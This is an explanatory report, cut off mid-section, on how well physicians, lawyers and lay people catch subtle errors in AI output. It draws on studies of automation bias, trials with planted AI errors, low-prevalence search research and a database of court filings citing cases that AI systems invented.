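# Domain Experts as a Check on Subtle AI Errors, and the Limits of That Check

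## Why experts are expected to catch AI errors that other users miss

AI systems that write text can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A subtle error is a mistake in fluent, plausible output that only someone who knows the subject or checks a source can notice. Physicians, lawyers, scientists and programmers use these systems in work they know well, so they may notice subtle errors that lay users, who have no training in the subject, would accept. An expert here is someone trained in the exact matter that an output concerns, so a cardiologist reading a tax memo is a lay user.

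Diet advice for pancreatic cancer illustrates the difference. The Guardian ran health queries through Google and sent the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of the search results, to charities, medical experts and patient groups. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, Search Engine Journal reported. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the examples relied on incomplete screenshots, and told the Guardian that the "vast majority" of its summaries are factual and helpful.

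The advice to eat a low-fat diet sounds sensible because the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, and it seems wise to spare a diseased organ. Patients also come up with this idea without AI. Dorothy House's *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a hospice leaflet, lists the low-fat diet as a common question and answers it with a capitalised "NO". Many of these patients lose weight because they digest food poorly, and fatty foods help them regain it if they take enough replacement enzymes with the meal. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* likewise says that patients don't need to avoid any food because of the cancer itself, and that anyone who has lost weight should avoid low-fat products.

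A dietitian who treats these patients knows all this before she reads the summary. Even if she had forgotten the rule, a recommendation to cut calories for people who are losing weight would strike her as odd, and she would know to look up the guidance on enzyme doses. A lay user could find the charity's page in a minute or two, but would see no reason in the summary to search for it.

### The case for wide deployment

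The hope that experts will catch such errors is part of a broader argument for releasing AI systems to the public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls this argument "iterative deployment" in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company releases a series of gradually more capable systems and learns from the use of each one how to make the next one safe. Public use of these systems, it writes, provides "valuable feedback on their risks and benefits", and on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an earlier post about two years of outside access to its models, which began in June 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that research alone would have taught it far less.

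Google made a similar point in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about some odd results the search feature of that name produced in 2024. The post says that Google tested the feature before launch with samples of typical queries, trials on a proportion of search traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Still, the company wrote, "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

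Neither company claims that expert users in particular will find the faults, but that is a small inference from what they do claim. Millions of users ask about far more subjects than any test team can cover, and some of them are specialists in those subjects. When these specialists notice errors in ordinary use that other users miss, they are in effect checking the system for everyone else.

The argument is stronger for misuse, which a company can look for in the requests it receives, than for subtle errors. When a user believes a wrong answer about diet, the record of the conversation may look just like that of a helpful one. Learning about subtle errors from deployment therefore depends heavily on someone recognising the mistake and complaining.

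### From error to correction

Experts can catch an error only if they see it, and this happens less often than the number of users suggests. A dietitian who specialises in pancreatic cancer has little reason to ask a search engine what her patients should eat, but her patients do ask. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, points out that nobody else sees the answer in a person's private AI thread, so nobody challenges it. In the pancreatic cancer case, a newspaper had to bring the answer to the specialist's attention.

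The expert must then notice the error, confirm that the output is wrong and not their own memory, and report it to someone who can correct the system or the record. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that this last step barely exists for health advice, because when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting the harm. His article is a position piece and gives no count of lost complaints.

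Finally, whoever receives the report must act on it. The Guardian's experts had also objected to summaries that listed "normal" ranges for liver blood tests, because a person with serious liver disease can have normal results. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, which carried the Guardian's follow-up report, Google removed the summaries for only two exact search phrases, and the shorter query "lft reference range" still produced one. Google left up summaries about cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong", saying that they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice.

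The number of errors that get through all these steps is a product:

corrections = wrong answers × share reaching an expert × share noticed × share confirmed × share reported × share acted on

Each share counts only the errors that passed the previous step. As an invented example, suppose that a system gives 10,000 wrong answers, that 5% of them reach an expert in the subject, that the experts notice 40% of those, and that they report 5% of what they notice. The 10,000 errors shrink to 500, then to 200, then to 10 reports. This assumes that experts confirm everything they notice. If they confirmed only 80%, and the company acted on half of the reports, it would correct four errors. Trials with physicians and studies of reporting systems have measured some of these shares.

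Doubling the share at any one link doubles the number of reports from 10 to 20, so by that measure every link matters equally. But some links have more room to improve than others.

| Share | Starting value | Reports if it doubles | Reports if it rises by 10 percentage points | Reports if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches an expert | 5% | 20 | 30 | 200 |
| Noticed | 40% | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |
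| Reported | 5% | 20 | 30 | 200 |

With these numbers, training experts until they never missed an error would produce 25 reports, while persuading them to report everything they already notice would produce 200. Raising the smallest shares would add the most reports, although the table doesn't show how much effort or money each improvement would take.

Not every wrong answer needs to be reported, because many repeat the same fault and a single report may be enough to fix it. In the example, each wrong answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a report. If one fault caused all 10,000 wrong answers, at least one report would be almost certain. The chance would be 63% for a fault that caused 1,000 of them and just under 10% for a fault that caused 100. Wide deployment should therefore be much more likely to expose common faults than rare ones.

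That calculation assumes that each expert's chance of noticing an error is independent of every other expert's. If the average detection rate is 40% because every expert has a 40% chance of catching every error, the chance that ten experts all miss the same wrong answer is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%. But experts who learned from the same textbooks may all recognise the same 40% of errors and overlook the other 60%. Ten of them would then catch no more errors than one, and nobody would report the overlooked errors, however often users met them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies correlated errors between people and machines as the most dangerous case, and gives the example of a person who defers uncritically to incorrect AI output.

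### Detection, false alarms and automation bias

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker recognises as wrong. It reveals little on its own, since a person who marked every output as wrong would have a detection rate of 100%. Judging a checker therefore also requires counting false alarms, which are correct outputs that the checker marks as wrong. False alarms waste the time of whoever investigates them and can make that person less willing to listen. In its review of research on automation, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes the same problem with machines that give warnings, where false alarms often lead people to stop using the machine altogether.

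Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, makes even people who know enough to catch an error less likely to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, both familiar from aviation and from monitoring tasks with older, non-AI systems. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission, while a physician who prescribes a wrong dose because the software recommended it makes an error of commission. Studies have also found automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions.

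An expert's detection rate therefore depends partly on how the work is arranged. Studies reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that people over-rely less on a machine's recommendation when they are asked to make their own decision before seeing it. Chatbot users usually see the answer before they have formed a view.

Users also rely heavily on visible signs of trouble to notice errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when the defect was silent and the checks passed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Subtle errors are silent by definition, so readers have to be suspicious without any visible warning.

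### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People find it hard to stay suspicious when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, particularly breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the images over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers and the readers knew they were in a study.

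The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pattern fits what psychologists call a criterion shift. A person who seldom meets a target demands stronger evidence before calling something a target, and stops searching sooner. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they argue that motivation cannot easily explain the gap, since readers should have tried harder when the patients appeared to be real. Controlled experiments also find that people miss more targets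 when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

Attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. Researchers in one project tried seven remedies, including having people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy helped searchers find more rare targets. It added short bursts of trials with many targets, during which searchers learned whether they had been right, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

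Reading a legal memo differs from scanning an image, so these percentages do not carry over directly to AI text. But people show a similar loss of attention when they supervise reliable machines. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which operators checked an automated system less as it failed less often. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people about everyday AI use, and one described the same effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

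As AI systems improve, their remaining errors could thus become harder to catch, although this need not cancel the improvement. Suppose the laboratory percentages applied to AI answers. Checkers would miss 16 errors from a system that erred in 100 of 1,000 answers, and 3 from a system that erred in 10. The share of errors missed would nearly double, but users would still be safer because fewer errors would reach them. When errors are rare, a checker's objections are also less likely to be justified. With 10 wrong answers in 1,000, a checker who performed like the radiologists in the clinic would catch 7 of them but also mark 198 correct answers as wrong, so about one objection in 29 would be justified.

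### What it costs to check an answer

Finding errors in an AI's output takes time and skill, and so does sorting the justified objections from the rest. Many organisations have no substitute for this work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it will require. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

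The effort required also depends on what is being checked. Checking whether a cited source exists usually takes the least effort, because someone without training in the subject can search a catalogue in minutes. Discovering a made-up source also tends to shock people into checking more. Another interviewee of Dissanayake and colleagues recalled that finding that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

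A memo can cite only real sources and still misstate all of them. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work than confirming that the source exists, because someone has to obtain the document and read it. Reading a court judgment or a clinical trial report may also take professional training.

A long argument, such as a mathematical proof, is even harder to check. One false step can invalidate the conclusion, so the checker has to follow every step, and a reader who finds no flaw may have missed one. Checking can be nearly as hard as doing the work. This weakens a common remedy for over-reliance, which is to have the system explain itself. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

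Even an expert with unlimited time cannot tell in advance whether a prediction is correct. An oncologist can judge whether an AI system has good reasons to forecast that a new drug will succeed in trials, but the forecast could still turn out right or wrong whether those reasons are good or bad.

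## Doctors, trainees and lay people shown wrong medical answers

Records of ordinary use cannot show how many wrong answers physicians accept, because nobody records an error that everyone misses. Researchers therefore plant errors in outputs and count how many people notice them. Some medical experiments have shown the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of training. Others have tested how many errors experienced physicians miss.

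### Seniority and specialisation

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

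| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. On the 12 wrong ones, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating five or six times on average, and the least experienced two or three times. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

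These figures overstate the damage the wrong suggestions did. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. Some of the 80% success on the other images presumably came from the suggestions too.

An experiment with brain scans supplies the missing baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers searched 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with software that marked suspected aneurysms and once without it. The researchers chose ten of the scans because a commercial program had marked a harmless feature on them, such as a loop in a vessel, so the readers faced real software errors rather than planted ones.

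Without the software, readers at every level of seniority were certain that there was no aneurysm at about 60% of the spots it falsely marked. When the three trainees could see the false marks, their figure fell from 63% to 23%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three general radiologists' figure fell from 60% to 47%, which could easily be chance. The figure for the three neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain and nerves, stayed at 63%.

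The neuroradiologists may have kept to their own judgment because a mark on an artery is easy to check. A specialist can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless loop. A BI-RADS rating is a judgment about what an image means, so checking it involves much the same work as making it. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, offers a similar explanation for why AI helps physicians more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, and calls it an untested hypothesis. There were only three neuroradiologists, so the result could also reflect who happened to take part.

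The trainees' trust in the software also helped them find real aneurysms. They found 69% on their own and all of them with the software. A trainee who learned to ignore the software's marks would avoid the false alarms but lose that gain. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a breast rating after seeing AI output said they sometimes did so because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

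Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an older and much larger comparison. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays that came with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

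The radiologists were better at recognizing bad advice. They rated the quality of inaccurate advice 1.0 points lower than that of accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, but the label had no measurable effect on their diagnoses. Rating the advice lower did little to protect them. They performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better.

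Among the radiologists, 28% correctly diagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Radiologists were therefore right in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%.

Gaube and colleagues gave each physician wrong advice on only two cases, which is too few to support their conclusion that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would resist both and a quarter would resist neither, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible. A hospital that wanted to identify its best checkers would need to test its doctors on many more errors.

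### What lay readers accept

None of these participants were lay users, since even the trainees had medical degrees. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the public in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer health questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 model answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers sorted them into high- and low-accuracy groups.

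In one experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten answers without knowing their source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. If "not valid" counts as an objection, their detection rate for AI answers was 13% and their false alarm rate was 5%. They objected to the doctors' answers more often than to the AI answers that physicians had rated less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

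The study is weaker evidence of gullibility than its title suggests. An answer was labeled low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have contained no definite mistake. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI, and physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Six others who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that the public accepted may therefore have been more accurate than their label implied.

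Physicians did not do the same task under the same conditions, so the 13% is not directly comparable to the radiologists' 50%. GPT-3 was also an old model by 2024. Newer systems make fewer mistakes but write more fluently, and lay readers have little besides the writing to judge an answer by.

### Physicians with training in AI

In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. As a group, the radiologists in the X-ray experiment misjudged about half of the cases where they received wrong advice. These radiologists were experts in reading images, but not necessarily in how AI systems fail. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested physicians who had studied both medicine and AI.

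Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients.

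The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the other 22 to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six vignettes. Using the recommendations was optional, and everyone could also consult conventional medical resources. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

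Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the choice of further tests. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The planted errors also made the participating physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group).

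This score measures harm to reasoning, not detection of errors. A physician who recognises that a recommendation is wrong but cannot work out the right diagnosis still loses marks, while one who never opens the recommendation can score full marks. A physician may also reject the wrong diagnosis but keep an unnecessary test that came with it.

A rough calculation can still suggest how many errors the physicians missed. If the averages cover all six vignettes, and the planted errors did no harm in the three vignettes without them, the second group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of the clean vignettes and about 62% of the flawed ones. If 30% of the physicians ignored ChatGPT and did as well as the first group, those who consulted it were right about half the time when it was wrong. That is close to the radiologists' accuracy with wrong advice, though these assumptions may not hold.

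The course did not protect these physicians from the planted errors, but it may have helped. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, and good recommendations may have raised the first group's score of 84.9%. If so, the planted errors did less harm relative to working without AI than the 14-point gap suggests. The benefit of good recommendations may have been small, since physicians in another trial Sánchez reviews scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

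### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

People solving a vignette expect to think hard, but physicians also use AI for routine work, such as answering messages that patients send through a clinic's website. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems already use AI to help with these messages. The physician reads the AI's draft, edits it if necessary and sends it.

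Biro and colleagues simulated this work in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician handled 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. In the third, the AI missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and in the fourth it mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for a stomach bug.

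In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 missed the misspelt medicine, although anyone who knows the name can see that mistake without thinking about the patient. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

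Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, between a fifth and two fifths must have edited a faulty draft but left the error in. An edit shows that someone read the draft, but they may have been fixing the tone. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, but the number of edits doesn't show how many errors remained.

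In 2026, Dartmouth researchers published a much larger study, which analysed 146,000 real conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. It compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. One 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested telling her that the drug might require some changes in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

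The physician caught the problem by thinking of a question missing from the draft. This study shows that physicians improve AI drafts in practice, but it cannot give a detection rate because it uses clinicians' replies as the standard. It would not count an error that the clinician also missed.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, gave an idea of how much work checking takes. He said that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that if they have to change 75% of a draft, writing the reply from scratch may be quicker. He guessed that the drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians edited less than 30% of the text. The researchers have not yet measured how long the editing takes, but they found that adapting the AI to how individual physicians write made drafts 33% more accurate and reduced editing by 26%.

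### When the AI leaves something out

The missed diabetic emergency was an error of omission. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and a physician could have agreed with every sentence. To see the error, the physician had to reread the parent's message and consider what else could explain the symptoms. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it.

AI can also make experts overlook things they would have found on their own. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers on the same cases, so an unusual group of readers cannot explain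 the difference.

Physicians who see one patient at a time cannot detect some other failures. A false alarm about one patient looks like an ordinary mistake, and only someone who adds up thousands of patients can see how often such mistakes happen. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers then checked its performance across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Physicians and nurses must have met many of these errors, but as Sánchez notes, nobody had recognised how poorly the program performed while it was in routine use.

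### A warning signal from three other models

Software might point out the bad recommendations that physicians often miss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The design resembled that of the first trial. Participants diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Physicians needed at least ten hours of training with language models to take part, according to the trial's registry entry on DecenTrialz.

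Both groups received the flawed recommendations, but one group also saw two kinds of warning. The first was a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a rating of the recommendation in each case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

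The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Qazi and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in June 2026.

The traffic light may work better than a general caution because it shows a physician which answer to distrust. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, which describes the trial, adds that the students already gave little weight to advice attributed to ChatGPT, so the warnings may have had little influence to reduce. Because Qazi and colleagues always showed the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, their result cannot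 show which one helped.

The trial also could not measure how much of the harm the warnings undid, because no group received error-free recommendations. If planted errors lowered these physicians' scores by 14 points, as in the earlier trial, the warnings undid about half of that drop. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants.

A bigger uncertainty is whether other models would catch errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. When a researcher replaces a sound recommendation with a wrong one, ChatGPT would probably not have written the wrong one, and other models are likely to disagree with it. But a spontaneous mistake may come from a gap in the medical literature that all four models learned from. The three raters could then make the same mistake and show the physician a green light, giving her another reason to accept it. The trial's result applies to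 errors on which the models disagree, which may be easier to catch.

The signal can also flag good advice. Half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so a warning had a fair chance of being right. In a clinic where errors are rare, most red lights would probably be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

### How the results might differ in practice

All of these experiments differ from ordinary medical work, and not always in ways that exaggerate the problem.

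Small samples make these results uncertain. For an error that 13 of 20 physicians missed, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. Biro and colleagues also used only four errors. Another four might have been much easier or harder to catch, and adding more physicians would not solve that. Small studies are also more likely to be published if they find a striking effect, so the literature probably overstates somewhat how often people miss errors. However, Gaube and colleagues tested 265 physicians and also found that many followed wrong advice.

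Using invented cases could make these experiments overstate or understate how much physicians miss. Participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may try less hard than they would in a clinic. Being in a study may equally make people more careful. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. A written vignette is also tidier than a real patient's history, with the important facts already selected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on AI diagnostic support comes from such fixed texts or structured tasks.

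Errors were probably much more common in these studies than they are in practice. Wrong advice made up 22% of the drafts in the message simulation and half of the recommendations in both Pakistani trials. Rarer errors would do less total harm. If only 5% of the recommendations in the first trial had been wrong, and each had done the same damage, the average loss would have been 1.4 points instead of 14. But physicians would probably miss a larger share of the errors, as radiologists do when cancers are rare. Biro and colleagues thought their participants might already have become less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

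Physicians often miss an AI system's mistakes in experiments, but patients can still benefit from the system. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and the AI group had no more cancers diagnosed between screening rounds than the standard group. The trial provides little evidence about how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

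Physicians probably catch more wrong answers in practice than in the diagnostic experiments, which had no patient present. A physician who doubts a recommendation can ask another question or examine the patient again, and a patient whose treatment isn't working may come back. This difference matters less for the message simulation, because physicians answering real messages don't have the patient in front of them either.

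*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers tested whether they could tell from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and a classification analysis did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is more reassuring about wholesale copying than about errors, because the analysis did not test how physicians responded to wrong assessments. Also, a physician who copied a correct assessment would write much the same note as one who reached it alone.

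Most of these experiments also test physicians only over a short period, so they cannot show whether physicians' skill changes as they get used to AI. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights growths during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the software, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

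## Lawyers and invented court cases

The physicians in these experiments often had to weigh symptoms or interpret an image to see that the AI was wrong. Lawyers have an easier task when an AI system invents a court decision, because they can usually look up within minutes whether it exists. They also have strong reasons to look. Their training covers finding and reading decisions, they answer professionally for whatever they sign, and a court that discovers an invented case may punish them in a public order. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each for filings with more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations. No filing, the judges wrote, should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*

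If expertise and an easy check were enough, invented cases would hardly ever reach a judge. They have reached judges in dozens of countries.

### What the count of decisions includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known record, a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists court decisions that deal with AI "hallucinations", the usual word for material that an AI system makes up. Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, not if the other side merely alleged it. He makes a few exceptions where the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

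The earliest decisions date from June 2023. The database held 149 cases by June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025), about 712 by late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The growth may now be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better AI models and tools. But some of the decline is probably due to delay, because he keeps finding older decisions. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the latest total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held in late December 2025. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to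 rise in the same way. Judges may also be seeing fewer fabrications but missing more of the subtler errors, which would lower the count without making filings more accurate.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The database isn't enough to tell whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Researchers at Stanford tried to estimate this for four state courts. In Santa Clara County, they found hardly any signs of AI drafting in complaints from 2022, but by 2026 more than a third of the complaints they examined showed signs of it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. However, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

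The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and we see those only if the court then reported them. The total of 2,334 therefore doesn't show whether courts caught nearly every bad filing or one in a hundred.

### Lawyers and people without one

Many of the people in the database are lay users. It listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, and according to UNC Law Library, about 60% involve people representing themselves and 40% involve lawyers. Litigants without a lawyer also make up the largest group in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of its entries as involving such litigants, 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

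Lawyers probably catch more of these errors than lay users do, but the split is poor evidence for it. Lee warns that his figures don't establish comparative error rates, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits. The two groups may also face different scrutiny. When someone without a lawyer sues a company, the filing will usually be read by an opposing lawyer who subscribes to a legal database. A lawyer whose opponent has no lawyer can expect a much less thorough reader.

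The same caution applies to comparisons among lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She also says such firms dominate the profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless.

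Large firms have more people to check a filing, but those people don't always catch invented citations. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) describes a nationally prominent firm with written AI policies and an AI committee. Two of its lawyers prepared a pair of routine motions in an Alabama prison case and a third reviewed them, yet the firm filed both with citations that ChatGPT had invented.

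### From a false citation to a sanction

*Mata v. Avianca*, the first of these cases to become widely known, began as an ordinary injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to find decisions that would help keep his client's claim from being dismissed. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading the decisions it cited.

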